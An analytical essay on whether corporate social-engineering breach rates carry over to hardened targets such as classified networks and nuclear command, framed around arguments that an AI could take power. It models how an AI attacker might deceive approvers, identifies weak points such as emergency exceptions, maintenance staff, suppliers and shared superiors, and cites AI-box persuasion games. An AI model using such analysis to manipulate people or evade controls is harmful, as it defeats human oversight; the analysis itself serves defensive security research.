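# Do social engineering breach rates at ordinary companies carry over to the most hardened targets?

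## The argument from ordinary companies to hardened targets

Attackers often get into ordinary companies by deceiving employees, who might answer a fake message or read out a password to a caller claiming to be from the IT department. Some writers on AI risk argue that an AI system trying to take power from humans could get into classified networks, intelligence agencies and nuclear command the same way, because people staff those too.

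The inference has four premises:

1. Attackers often breach ordinary organisations through their people.
2. Whatever makes this so at ordinary organisations also holds at hardened targets, the organisations and systems that states protect most heavily.
3. An AI would do at least as well as the attackers behind the existing record.
4. A takeover would have to pass through hardened targets, and the compromise that people yield there would be enough for it.

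The conclusion needs all four premises, but a writer can hold some of them without the others. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 blog post by Holden Karnofsky, comes close to premise 3 and to the second half of premise 4. Karnofsky supposes that AI systems coordinate against humanity and considers whether they could win. The means he lists include recruiting human allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail or sincere promises, threatening political leaders and company heads, and infiltrating computer systems worldwide until the AIs can "disable or control most others' equipment". He doesn't use breach statistics and relies mainly on how many AIs there could be. On his assumptions, whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Some of his routes also avoid the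 hardened targets, with the AIs earning money, having human allies rent property for them, and building their own weapons. If such a route works, premise 4 is false but the danger remains, so refuting the inference from company breaches would not affect much of his case.

By contrast, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a "side channel", a way round a security protocol. They hypothesise that an AI could not count on persuading anyone and would risk detection if it relied on persuasion. Defenders can make this route harder still by requiring several people to authorise an action or by splitting a secret among several holders. This is an objection to premise 2 and, in part, to premise 3. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present it as a hypothesis that still needs formal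 work and testing.

For premise 1, the report examines the company breach figures and what they measure. Premise 2 gets the longest discussion, which first covers how hardening changes what one deceived person can give away, then the records of classified networks, intelligence agencies and nuclear command. Premise 3 depends on whether an AI attacker would do better than human attackers have, and premise 4 depends on which targets a takeover would need.

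### What the terms cover

Official definitions of social engineering differ in scope. NIST's *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects several. The narrowest covers only attempts to trick someone into revealing information, such as a password; a wider one adds gaining unauthorised access and committing fraud. SNIA's *social engineering*, from the dictionary of a data-storage trade association, gives an international standard's definition, which covers manipulating people into "performing actions or divulging confidential information". The wide sense is more useful for a question about takeover, since an attacker may want people to take actions as well as reveal information. In this sense, social engineering means getting a person to give access, information or help by deceiving or manipulating them. Phishing uses a deceptive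 message, usually one that asks for a click or a password. Pretexting uses an invented identity or situation to build trust.

Here an insider is a person with authorised access who misuses it, whether as a volunteer, a recruit or a dupe. This is narrower than the definition in *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which covers anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The page lists threats ranging from carelessness and honest mistakes, including clicking a link in a phishing email, to deliberate theft or sabotage and collusion with an outsider. CISA revised its insider threat guide in 2026, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) describes the same range from malice to accident.

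Only some insiders are victims of social engineering. An insider who was duped is a victim by definition, and one who was recruited may be. But one who volunteered secrets to a foreign government out of anger or for money may not have been manipulated at all. Counting the people who betrayed an agency is therefore not the same as counting successful deceptions, though both counts are relevant to how far the agency can trust its staff.

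A hardened target is an organisation or system that combines isolation, vetted staff, divided authority and monitoring against state-level attackers. One of these measures alone is not enough. Many companies monitor their networks closely but connect them to the internet and employ staff whom no government has vetted.

Isolation often means an air gap, the physical separation of a network from the internet and from less protected networks. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines the term strictly: the two systems have no physical connection, and data passes between them only by hand, under human control. Shirey's example is a person who carries a disk across a room from one computer to another. An air gap in this sense removes the attacker's direct connection, but an attack can still get through by way of the people who move data across the gap. This is how the worm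 agent.btz could reach classified US military networks in 2008.

The vetted staff are cleared persons, whom a government has investigated and authorised to see classified information. Divided authority usually means a two-person rule, which requires at least two authorised people to act together before a sensitive action can happen. Nuclear command and control depends on both. It consists of the people, procedures and systems that a state uses to authorise or prevent nuclear use and to transmit orders.

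An attack tree, a diagram that Shirey also defines, shows how divided authority affects an attacker. The root is the attacker's goal, and the branches are the steps that could achieve it. The attacker needs only one step to succeed at an OR-node, but every step at an AND-node. A company where any of a thousand employees could let an attacker in has an OR-node with a thousand branches, and each new hire adds another. A two-person rule creates an AND-node, because the attacker must succeed against both people. Most real organisations have both kinds of node, so their protection depends on where the AND-nodes are. For example, a rule that two people must approve a weapon's release does little to protect documents that either of them can read alone.

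That last case depends on the difference between information access and control access. Information access is the ability to read or copy what a target holds, while control access is the ability to make the target do something, such as change a system or release a weapon. Shirey similarly distinguishes a passive attack, which tries to learn or use information without affecting the system's resources, from an active attack, which tries to alter those resources or affect how they work. US rules on classified information concern information access. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". Someone can have a great deal of access in that sense and no power to operate anything. Information can help an attacker gain control later, but that is a further step with its own chance of failure, and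 premise 4 depends on it wherever a takeover would need control.

### Base rates and the choice of comparison

A base rate is how often an event happens in a defined group, called the reference class, over a defined period or number of attempts. If 30% of the organisations in a group suffered a breach last year, and we know nothing else about a target in that group, then 30% is a reasonable first estimate of its chance of a breach this year.

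The proviso is difficult because any target belongs to many groups. An air-gapped defence network is a computer network, a government network, a network that foreign intelligence services try to enter, and an air-gapped network, and the frequency of compromise may differ widely between these groups. Broad groups have many cases, but most are unlike the target. Narrowing the group improves the fit but may leave only five cases, or none that anyone has published.

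Premise 2 amounts to the claim that the broad group is good enough for estimating the breach rate at hardened targets. Its defenders can argue that social engineering exploits the same traits in both settings, since people in a secret agency also get tired, trust colleagues and like to be helpful. An opponent has to identify differences that would change the rate. Armed guards don't stop a persuasive phone call, but a rule that the person who takes the call cannot act alone might lower the rate considerably.

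### Four rates that are easy to confuse

Discussions of breaches mix at least four quantities, each with its own denominator.

The often-quoted 62% for company breaches is a human-element share, the percentage of recorded breaches in which a person's action played a part. Because it is a percentage of breaches, it doesn't measure how often breaches happen. A firm whose only breach in twenty years came through a deceived employee has a share of 100%, while a firm with ten breaches in a year, six of them through people, has a share of 60% even though it is much easier to breach.

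Success per attempt is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. The term can cover both a single message to one employee and a campaign of several months against a whole organisation.

When most people call an organisation easy or hard to break into, they are thinking of compromises per target per year, which depends on both the number of attempts and each attempt's chance of success. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. An organisation that stops 99% of attempts can therefore still be compromised in most years.

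The rate of betrayals per person per year applies to insiders, above all to cleared people. Even if that rate is very low, a large agency can lose secrets regularly while a small group almost never does. If one cleared person in 100,000 betrays an agency in a given year, an agency with 50,000 of them should expect a betrayal about every two years. At the same rate, a team of ten would expect one every 10,000 years.

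### From a known count to a success rate

Nearly everything the public can learn about hardened targets arrives as a count of known cases. One relation connects such a count to the quantity in dispute:

**known compromises = attempts × success rate × chance of detection × chance of disclosure**

Detection here means that someone notices a successful compromise, and disclosure means that a detected compromise becomes public. An attempt that guards or software stop halfway counts as a failure and lowers the success rate. Better monitoring therefore lowers the success rate by stopping more attempts, and raises the detection rate by catching more of the compromises that still succeed.

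Two invented targets show how little the count settles by itself. Each has two known compromises over ten years.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 100 |
| Success rate | 0.1% | 20% |
| Compromises | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of detection | 50% | 50% |
| Detected compromises | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of disclosure | 40% | 20% |
| **Known compromises** | **2** | **2** |

An attempt on Target B is 200 times as likely to succeed as an attempt on Target A, but their published records are identical because Target B is attacked far less often and is more secretive. To calculate the success rate, an outsider would have to divide the known count by the other three terms, which are usually unavailable for secret organisations.

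There were at least as many compromises as known cases, but the count doesn't limit how many more there could have been. A record with no known cases needs particular care. If compromises are rare and independent, and the expected number of known cases over some period is one, the chance of seeing none is still about 37%.

Information access and control access also differ in how likely a breach is to be detected and disclosed. A spy can copy a file without anyone noticing for years. An unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon would be very hard to miss and almost as hard to conceal. The absence of known cases is therefore stronger evidence about control access, where misuse would be this visible, than about information access, though in both cases it may mean only that few attackers tried.

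An AI could beat the human record by changing any of the first three terms: it could make more attempts, persuade better in each, or hide its successes longer. The several hundred million copies in the Cold Takes post would first increase the number of attempts, and the simple formula for repeated tries would then make success look close to certain. But that formula holds only if each attempt leaves the next one's chances unchanged. At a monitored target, a failed approach may put the staff on guard or lead to an investigation, so an attacker who is detected, a risk Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe, could lose more than that one attempt.

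## What the company figures measure

The best-known evidence for premise 1 is an annual survey by Verizon, the US telecommunications company. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches at organisations in 145 countries between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. The human-element share was 62%, up from 60% a year earlier, but the rise is too small to mean much.

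That share covers more than social engineering. Verizon includes any unintentional human contribution, so a clerk who emails a file to the wrong address counts alongside an employee who reads out a password to an impostor. In the 2025 edition's breakdown, reproduced by the internet security company DomainTools, misused passwords and other credentials appeared in 32% of breaches, social engineering in 23%, errors in 14%, and contact with malicious software in 7%. One breach can fall into several categories. The largest category, credentials, is also the hardest to interpret, because an attacker may have tricked someone into giving up a password or bought it from a criminal whose software copied it off a laptop.

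The figures for how breaches began fit premise 1 more closely. In the 2026 data, 16% of breaches began with phishing and 6% with pretexting. Exploited software flaws were the starting point in 31%, the most common for the first time, and stolen credentials in 13%. These percentages cover about 19,900 breaches and exclude those caused by staff errors or insiders misusing their access, so roughly 4,400 breaches began with deception in a single year. Premise 1 is true in that sense, though the share that began with deception is closer to a fifth than three-fifths.

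Verizon counts an event as a breach only if data demonstrably reached someone unauthorised, so its breach figures measure access to information. An attack that shut down a system without taking any data would be counted among the roughly 31,000 "incidents", a broader category that the headline percentages don't describe.

### Whose breaches are in the data

Nearly a hundred organisations contribute cases, including firms that investigate breaches, insurers, security vendors, and public bodies such as CISA, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and Britain's National Crime Agency. Verizon adds its own investigations and publicly disclosed cases. For the 2026 edition it also gathered records in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns and on groups that use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

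A case enters Verizon's data only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed, the record had enough detail, and a contributor obtained it. Verizon acknowledges that publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to enter its sample and classified ones less likely. One contributor, the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, vets people who hold security clearances, but neither the CIA nor the National Security Agency contributes.

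The sample also includes few breaches at organisations known to be large. Verizon counts 7,153 breaches at organisations with up to 1,000 staff and 466 at bigger ones. The organisation's size is unknown for the other 15,000 or so.

The mix of cases also affects the human-element share, which is 45% among small and medium-sized businesses and 69% in public administration. The small-business cases come almost entirely from outside criminals after money, many of them using ransomware. Government bodies often have to report more kinds of event, in more detail, and a large part of what they report is misdirected post. The gap is therefore not evidence that government staff are easier to fool than small-business staff.

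### Why 62% is not a rate

The share of breaches that involve people doesn't measure how often breaches happen, either at a single firm or across an industry. If one group of 1,000 organisations had 100 breaches a year and another group of the same size had one, both would have a human-element share of 100% as long as people played a part in every breach.

Verizon's data can't give a breach rate because they lack a denominator, the number of organisations that could have appeared in them, including those that had no breach. In an appendix to the report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns that although ransomware was present in 48% of breaches, this doesn't mean an organisation has a 48% chance of being hit by it.

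Hardening can raise the human-element share of breaches even while making the target safer. Suppose a group of organisations has 100 breaches a year, 62 involving people and 38 purely technical, and better defences prevent 80% of the first kind and 95% of the second. About 12 breaches involving people and two technical ones remain, so the human-element share rises from 62% to about 87%. A rising share therefore doesn't by itself show that organisations have become more vulnerable through their staff.

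Even if most known compromises of classified systems involved people, that would not show that those systems are breached as often as companies are. If only a small share did, attackers might have had easier technical routes, so the figure would not show that staff resist deception well.

### Government bodies and utilities

Public administration and utilities, such as power and water suppliers, look closer to hardened targets than the average company does. In public administration, 69% of the 2,410 breaches involved a human element. People inside the organisation were responsible for 44% of breaches, compared with 12% across all industries. Espionage was a motive in 33% of the public administration cases with a known motive, and in 71% of those at utilities.

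Few of the people behind the 44% would resemble a recruited spy. Errors make up 31% of the sector's breaches, and in 88% of those errors somebody sent information to the wrong recipient. Verizon attributes this to the volume of letters and emails that governments send. Most of the deliberate misuse was mishandling of data, such as sending it through an unapproved channel for convenience. Deliberate abuse of access, usually for personal benefit, accounted for 18% of the misuse cases.

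Verizon also cautions that its government cases come from a small number of contributors, which makes the results more prone to bias. The category includes both town councils and defence ministries, and Verizon doesn't report them separately. The sector's most common error occurs in mass mailings such as tax notices, which aren't sent from classified networks, so it rarely occurs there.

The espionage figures show that states attack these organisations and sometimes succeed. They don't show how many attempts failed, or whether the successful ones relied on social engineering. In one of Verizon's examples, the Chinese state group known as Silk Typhoon got into the US Treasury by exploiting a flaw in a supplier's cloud-based support software. Across public administration, 40% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and 20% with phishing.

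The utilities figure comes from 597 breaches, and Verizon could identify only seven of them as being at organisations with more than 1,000 staff. Verizon also collected espionage campaigns in bulk, which may have raised the percentage because one campaign can add many victims with the same motive. The figure counts breaches of data, so it would include a spy who copied a power company's engineering plans but got no closer to the systems that control the power. It therefore doesn't measure how hard those systems are to reach, and it is even weaker evidence about networks that hold state secrets.

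### How often one message works

Breach surveys record only successful attacks, so they don't measure how often attempts succeed. Better evidence of that comes from employers who send fake phishing emails to their own staff and count how many people fall for them.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large US medical centre. The trial covered 19,789 full-time employees, from doctors and nurses to finance staff. The centre randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that got none. About once a month for eight months in 2023, each employee received a simulated phishing email. The centre used ten emails and varied their order between groups. The university described this as the largest study of anti-phishing training to date in its announcement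 of the results, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*.

An employee failed by clicking the link in the email. The failure rate ranged from 1.82% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.80% for one about holiday policy. An email about enrolling for staff benefits, a theme similar to holiday policy, had a failure rate of only 7.6%. Weighting each email by its number of recipients gives an average of about 12.7%. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, 25.9% clicked at least twice, and one person clicked every time.

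Trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a much smaller difference than that between weak and strong emails. Ho and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment by Lain and colleagues, who followed about 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and found that those with training failed more often than those without.

More recent numbers are lower. Verizon collected results from 8,395 simulated email campaigns and found a median click rate of 1.4%. The median for simulations by phone or text message was about 2%, but it came from only 35 campaigns. These records come from companies that sell such tests and involve no random assignment, so they are weaker evidence about causes than the San Diego trial. Differences between the messages could explain much of the gap, since 17 times as many people fell for the most effective email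 in San Diego as for the least effective. A failure rate therefore describes a particular message sent to particular people, and applying it to an intelligence agency requires arguing that both would be similar there.

A click is also only an early step toward a breach. The San Diego trial did not measure whether people then entered a password, and no attacker was waiting to use one.

### From one message to at least one victim

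The formula for repeated attempts also applies to one message sent to many people. If each of *N* recipients independently falls for it with probability *p*, then:

**P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ**

With *p* = 2% and *N* = 200, the chance that everyone resists is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so the chance of at least one victim is about 98%. The table shows how this chance changes with *p* and *N*.

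| Chance per person | 10 recipients | 50 recipients | 200 recipients | 1,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

This is the strongest statistical argument for premise 1, and it explains why defenders of large companies tend to assume that somebody will click. Halving the click rate to 1% through training would barely help, because there would still be an 87% chance that at least one of 200 recipients clicks. But the formula assumes that every recipient can be reached, recipients fail independently, and one failure is enough for the attacker.

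The assumption about reach held in the San Diego trial only because the security team exempted the test emails from the mail filter. In two of the months, the team set up the exemption wrongly for one group of employees, and the filter quarantined nearly all of that group's emails. Ho and colleagues reasonably left those results out, since they wanted to measure people and not filters. But an attacker has to get past the filter. If it stopped 190 of 200 messages, the chance of at least one victim at 2% per person would fall from 98% to 18%. A determined attacker would look for messages that get through, so the San Diego accident may overstate how much a filter would stop. Even so, *N* has to be the number of people who receive the message, which could be very small for a target whose important staff have no outside email at work.

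The 200 recipients don't respond independently, because they all get the same message and it may be a bad one. Suppose half of an attacker's messages fool nobody and the other half fool 4% of recipients. The average is still 2%, but the chance that a given message fools at least one of 200 people is about 50%, not the 98% that independence would imply. Colleagues also warn each other, and a single report can lead the security team to delete the message from everyone else's inbox. An attacker who can keep sending new messages over months regains some of the lost chance of success, unless the earlier failures have made the target more alert.

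The San Diego results allow a rough check of whether clicks were independent over time. Employees received about 7.5 emails each on average. If everyone had clicked independently at the average rate of 12.7%, about 64% would have clicked at least once. The actual figure was 56%. Some people were evidently more likely to click than others, so the clicks were concentrated among fewer employees. The estimate was only slightly too high, but the security team was running this campaign and wasn't working to stop it.

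Premise 2 depends most on the assumption that one failure is enough. The chance that a message leads to a compromise depends on more than the click rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the messages get past the filter, 10% of recipients click, and one click in ten gives the attacker usable access. Each message sent then has a 0.5% chance of success, but 200 messages have a 63% chance of producing at least one foothold. The value of that foothold depends on how far an attacker can move from one ordinary account. Verizon reports that in 16% of the organisations whose internal permissions were mapped, an attacker who started with low-level access had about an 80% chance or better of taking over a key administrator account or piece of infrastructure. In such a company, fooling almost any employee is nearly as useful to an attacker as fooling the person in charge of the network.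 Isolation and divided authority are meant to prevent one compromised account from giving an attacker that much control.

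## How hardening changes what one deceived person can give away

Under the at-least-one formula, a successful deception at a large company is close to certain because the attacker can reach everyone, can keep trying and needs only one victim. Premise 2 holds only if those three conditions also hold at hardened targets. Each of the usual safeguards undermines a different condition, except vetting, which affects none of them.

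### What each safeguard does to the formula

Isolation reduces the number of people whose mistakes can matter. On an air-gapped network, *N* is closer to the number of people who carry data across the gap or service the equipment than to the total number of staff. An attacker can still deceive the rest through their phones, home email and unclassified office accounts, but a password for a classified terminal is little use to someone who can't get to the terminal.

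Vetting only lowers *p*, the chance that a given person fails, and it probably reduces the number of volunteers and recruits more than the number of dupes. Investigators look at things like debts, foreign ties and past dishonesty, which bear on whether someone would betray a government on purpose. They learn much less about whether that person would believe a convincing message from a colleague. Vetting has limits even for recruits. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies nuclear security, told Stanford News (2017) that background checks are like "snapshots, not portraits", because people change after the check. He added that programmes that monitor staff for loyalty and stability aren't fully reliable either.

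Under need-to-know limits, each cleared person gets only the information their job requires, so deceiving one person still causes a compromise, but a smaller one. Suppose an agency with 1,000 staff divides its secrets into 50 compartments, each open to 20 people, and each person has a 2% chance of being deceived. An attacker who will accept any secret has 1,000 possible victims and is almost sure to get something. An attacker who wants a particular compartment has only 20 possible victims and about a 33% chance of success. An attacker who wants all 50 compartments has practically no chance of getting them this way, unless one person can open them all.

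A two-person rule removes the assumption that one failure is enough, though only for the actions that the rule covers.

Monitoring and the duty to report contacts make it harder for an attacker to keep trying. Monitoring can catch an intruder after a deception has worked, which limits how long a stolen account is useful. The duty to report requires cleared staff to tell security officers about suspicious approaches, including those they turned down. This can greatly reduce an attacker's chances. An attacker who approaches staff one at a time, with a 5% chance of success each time, will eventually succeed if the staff is big enough and nobody reports anything. If half of those who refuse also report the approach, and a report ends the campaign, the chance of ever succeeding is 0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.5), or about 9.5%, however large the staff. If only a tenth of those who refuse report it, the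 chance is 34%.

This simple model is too favorable to the defender. A report may not lead back to the attacker, who could start again under another identity, and people often ignore a strange message without reporting it. Software alone doesn't solve that problem. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, an overview drawing on 35 years of research, emphasizes human factors over purely technological approaches and acknowledges that significant gaps remain.

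### Any one of many, or all of several

Every extra employee helps an attacker who needs any one of *N* people, but every extra approver hurts one who needs all of *k*, because the chances multiply:

**P(all k) = pᵏ**

With *p* = 5% and three independent people, the chance that all three give in is 0.05³, or 0.0125% (one in 8,000). If any one of them were enough, the chance would be about 14%, more than a thousand times higher. The difference comes entirely from the rule about who can act, since the people and the lie are the same.

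This protection depends heavily on how persuasive the attacker is. At *p* = 50%, the chance of getting past all three people is 12.5%, and at 90% it is 73%. Raising *p* tenfold, from 5% to 50%, makes getting past all three a thousand times more likely. The rule works very well when *p* is small, and premise 3 addresses whether *p* would stay small against an AI.

The attacker's chances also depend on whether they need three particular people or any three from a longer list. If any three of ten authorised people can act together, and the attacker can approach all ten, the chance of winning over at least three is about 1.2%. With fifty authorised people, it is about 46%. A three-person rule can therefore give much less protection when the list of approvers is long.

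But the attacker would have to approach most of those fifty people, and nearly all would refuse. Anyone who refuses might also report the attempt. If half of the refusals lead to a report that ends the campaign, and the people already won over keep quiet, the chance of winning over three people is about 0.095³, or 0.09%, no matter how long the list is. A reporting duty therefore helps more at an organisation with a multi-person rule than at one where the attacker needs only a single success.

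### When people fail together

Multiplying the chances is valid only if the people fail independently. Engineers have long dealt with this problem because they often install two or three pumps or sensors so that one can fail safely. Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe several failures with one shared cause, which can undo the benefit of the spare parts. A framework prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute uses "common cause failure" only for dependent failures whose causes the analyst has not explicitly modeled.

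That definition fits the attack tree well. Three approvers appear as three branches under an AND-node, but the commander who could order all of them to approve may not appear. If the commander is missing, multiplying the three probabilities gives the wrong answer, because one order could produce all three approvals.

A simple model adds the missing cause. Let *b* be the chance that the approvers behave as one person, so that a lie that works on one works on all of them. The rest of the time they decide independently. Then:

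**P(success) = bp + (1 − b)pᵏ**

With *p* = 5%, *k* = 3 and *b* = 10%, the first term is 0.5% and the second is about 0.01%. The total is about 0.51%, about 40 times the figure for independent people, and almost all of it comes from cases where people fail together.

| People who must agree | b = 0 | b = 1% | b = 10% | b = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.30% | 0.73% | 2.6% |
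| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.062% | 0.51% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.05% | 0.50% | 2.5% |

Adding approvers can't lower the attacker's chance of success below *bp*. At *b* = 10%, going from three people to five barely lowers it, while cutting *b* to 1% makes success about eight times less likely. Even at *b* = 10%, an attacker is about ten times less likely to get past three people than one.

The model is closely related to the beta-factor model, which Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat say has been the de facto choice for such calculations since the safety standard IEC 61508 adopted it. It is crude even for machines, because it assumes that components are identical and that they fail either independently or all together. Two of three approvers may well share a weakness that the third lacks.

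A bigger difficulty in applying it to people under attack is that the attacker looks for the shared cause. Engineers can estimate the shared fraction from records of past pump breakdowns, but those breakdowns weren't chosen to do the most damage. The relevant *b* is therefore the highest one the attacker can find and use, and the 10% above is only an illustration.

A forged order could make people fail together. If three approvers each check that an order arrived through the right channel with the right codes, a forgery that fools the first will probably fool the others, because they are all making the same check. Asking them to confirm the order through separate channels would lower *b*.

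A shared belief could have the same effect without any forgery aimed at the approvers. If everyone on a shift believes that an exercise is under way, or that a system fault explains the odd readings, each of them will interpret a strange request in light of that belief. Discussing the request with colleagues will only confirm the belief.

A common superior may be the simplest case. If all the approvers report to the same person and rarely refuse that person's requests, they add little protection once an attacker has deceived or recruited the superior. The rule still requires three signatures, but the attacker needs to compromise only one person, so *k* is effectively one. A second approver from a separate chain of command is harder to reach this way, provided they can refuse without penalty.

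Extra people can also make each other less careful. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warns that adding guards may make nuclear sites less secure. He proposed three mechanisms: one failure that affects the whole group, guards who leave the work to others, and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simplified security system and found support for two of the three, including the shared failure. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent but not how common it is.

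Approvers may leave the checking to each other, each assuming that another has read the request properly. If this raised each person's chance of failing from 5% to 10%, three otherwise independent approvers would all fail 0.1% of the time, eight times as often as before.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that guards aren't independent components but showed that the result depends on an untested assumption. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard, and it no longer fell to zero. He knew of no public data on how strong these effects are.

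Bunn also pointed out that a very small team may have too few people to run a two-person rule. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, whereas one among twenty should make little difference. Adding staff therefore raises the chance that somebody fails but, if the organisation uses them well, reduces the damage.

Organisations that hand approvals to AI agents face a similar problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that having one AI agent act and another review the action provides weaker guarantees than using two humans. If both agents are copies of one model, an input that fools the first is likely to fool the second, so *b* could be close to 100%. An organisation that automates both roles could therefore lose most of the protection of its two-approver rule while still following it.

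### The RAND argument and a reply to it

The multi-person calculation is central to how Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat persuasion in their 2025 RAND report. They argue more broadly that some limits hold for any attacker, however intelligent, because they come from mathematics, information theory or the difficulty of acting on the physical world. In their example, Alice and Bob want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. AIvan's assumed abilities grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics. The defenders respond by moving keys offline, shielding their equipment, and adopting encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a truly random key as long as the message and never reused.

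If Alice and Bob use a one-time pad correctly, no amount of computing power can recover a message from its encrypted form alone. AIvan would have to get the key or the message from wherever they are kept, or from a person. Such strong technical security makes the people more important, so Vermeer and Heitzenrater introduce several approvers and split secrets. Because each extra person compounds AIvan's chances of failure, the full report concludes that defenders can make the chance of success "vanishingly small".

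Whether it would be that small depends on *b* and the number of attempts. With three independent people and *p* = 5%, AIvan would need more than 5,500 attempts for an even chance of success. With *b* = 10%, it would need about 135. Both figures assume the defenders learn nothing from the failures, which is unlikely at a monitored target. Still, 135 attempts is not many for an attacker that can work on many organisations at once.

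One reply to the RAND report argues that attackers of human ability have already beaten safeguards like those the report recommends, so it would be strange to expect those safeguards to stop a far more capable attacker. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, crossed an air gap, and people who hold keys or control access to shielded rooms can be manipulated. The reply adds that hardening takes years because defenders have to reassess their security repeatedly, and that AI abilities may grow faster than that. It describes the argument about several people acting together as the stronger part of the RAND case, but expresses doubt that the chance of this can be made as small as the report suggests.

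The point about past failures is correct but limited, because Vermeer and Heitzenrater expressly don't claim that perfect defence is possible. They want to increase the resources an attack requires and the chance of detecting it. One known success is weak evidence against that approach unless we know how many attempts were made. Stuxnet is also evidence about air gaps, whereas a persuasive counterexample to the multi-person claim would have to show somebody deceiving all the approvers of one action.

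The reply is more convincing about the strength of the attacker, because organisations design safeguards against a particular enemy. Bunn describes how US nuclear facilities plan against a "design basis threat", a specified number of attackers with specified abilities. A guard force that would defeat three attackers may lose to ten. Similarly, a three-person rule that works very well at *p* = 5% works poorly at 50%.

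There is a little evidence that a single person can be easy to persuade. In a few informal games more than a decade ago, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI that tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He often won, though not always. The games suggest that *p* for one isolated gatekeeper may be far above 5% when the persuader is skilled, but they don't test a rule that requires several people to agree.

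The objection about time is stronger against the wider RAND proposal, which covers civilian infrastructure, than against its application to hardened targets. Many hardened targets already have air gaps and vetted staff, and Bunn notes that two-person rules are routine in handling nuclear weapons. A power company or a laboratory might have to build most of this from scratch. Whether breach rates at companies carry over to existing hardened targets depends more on how well the safeguards there work than on how long they take to build.

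### Hardening on paper

Nearly every rule has exceptions for illness, deadlines or emergencies. Suppose a three-person rule applies 98% of the time and one person may act alone the other 2%. An attacker who strikes at a random time succeeds about 0.11% of the time, nine times as often as if the rule had no exceptions. An attacker who can wait for the exception, or cause it, has to deceive only one person and has a 5% chance of success, so the emergency procedure can matter more to security than the normal one.

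Maintenance staff are a more permanent exception. They have to bring equipment and data across the gap to repair an isolated network, update its software and make its backups. An administrator may also be able to read files in compartments they have no need to know about, so need-to-know limits that exempt administrators leave a way around all the compartments. Maintenance staff are few, which keeps *N* small, but deceiving one of them can be worth more than deceiving a hundred ordinary users.

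The company breach figures carry over most plainly to suppliers. Hardened organisations buy hardware, software and services from firms whose own staff may work on ordinary networks. Attackers got into the US Treasury, for example, through a supplier's support software, a route that doesn't depend on how well the target's own staff resist deception. An attacker who has breached a supplier must still get something harmful past the customer's checks and, at an isolated target, across the air gap. But breaching the supplier happens at a company, where the at-least-one formula applies much as before.

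Practice can also drift from procedure without anyone deciding to change it. Bunn mentions the need to fight complacency among people who guard against events that almost never occur. An approver who has seen a thousand genuine requests and no false ones has little reason to study the next one closely. After a few quiet years, *p* may be much higher than it was when the organisation introduced the rule.

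Adding security in a hurry can make things worse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered commercial nuclear power plants to strengthen their security. Bunn cites some evidence, from interviews with guards and other sources, that at some plants existing guards worked longer hours and became overtired, the rush to recruit put pressure on background checks and training, and concern about profits held down pay. A programme to harden many new sites against AI within a few years could have the same problems.

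Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They believe the same of the remaining cases, in which material disappeared without anyone noticing. Like the human-element share, this 100% is a share of successful attacks rather than a breach rate, and good fences and guards would tend to raise it by keeping outsiders out. But it does show that authorised access has been a way through nominally very strong defences.

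Tests can reveal some of the difference between how controls are designed and how they work in practice. Bunn describes exercises in which mock attackers try to break into US nuclear facilities, and he credits them with exposing weaknesses that the operators then corrected. A similar exercise could send one false request to all the approvers of an action and record how often they fail together, which would give a direct estimate of *b*. But the guards in Bunn's exercises know when they are being tested, and approvers given the same warning would probably read the request more carefully than usual.

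## Classified networks: what has got in and what has got out

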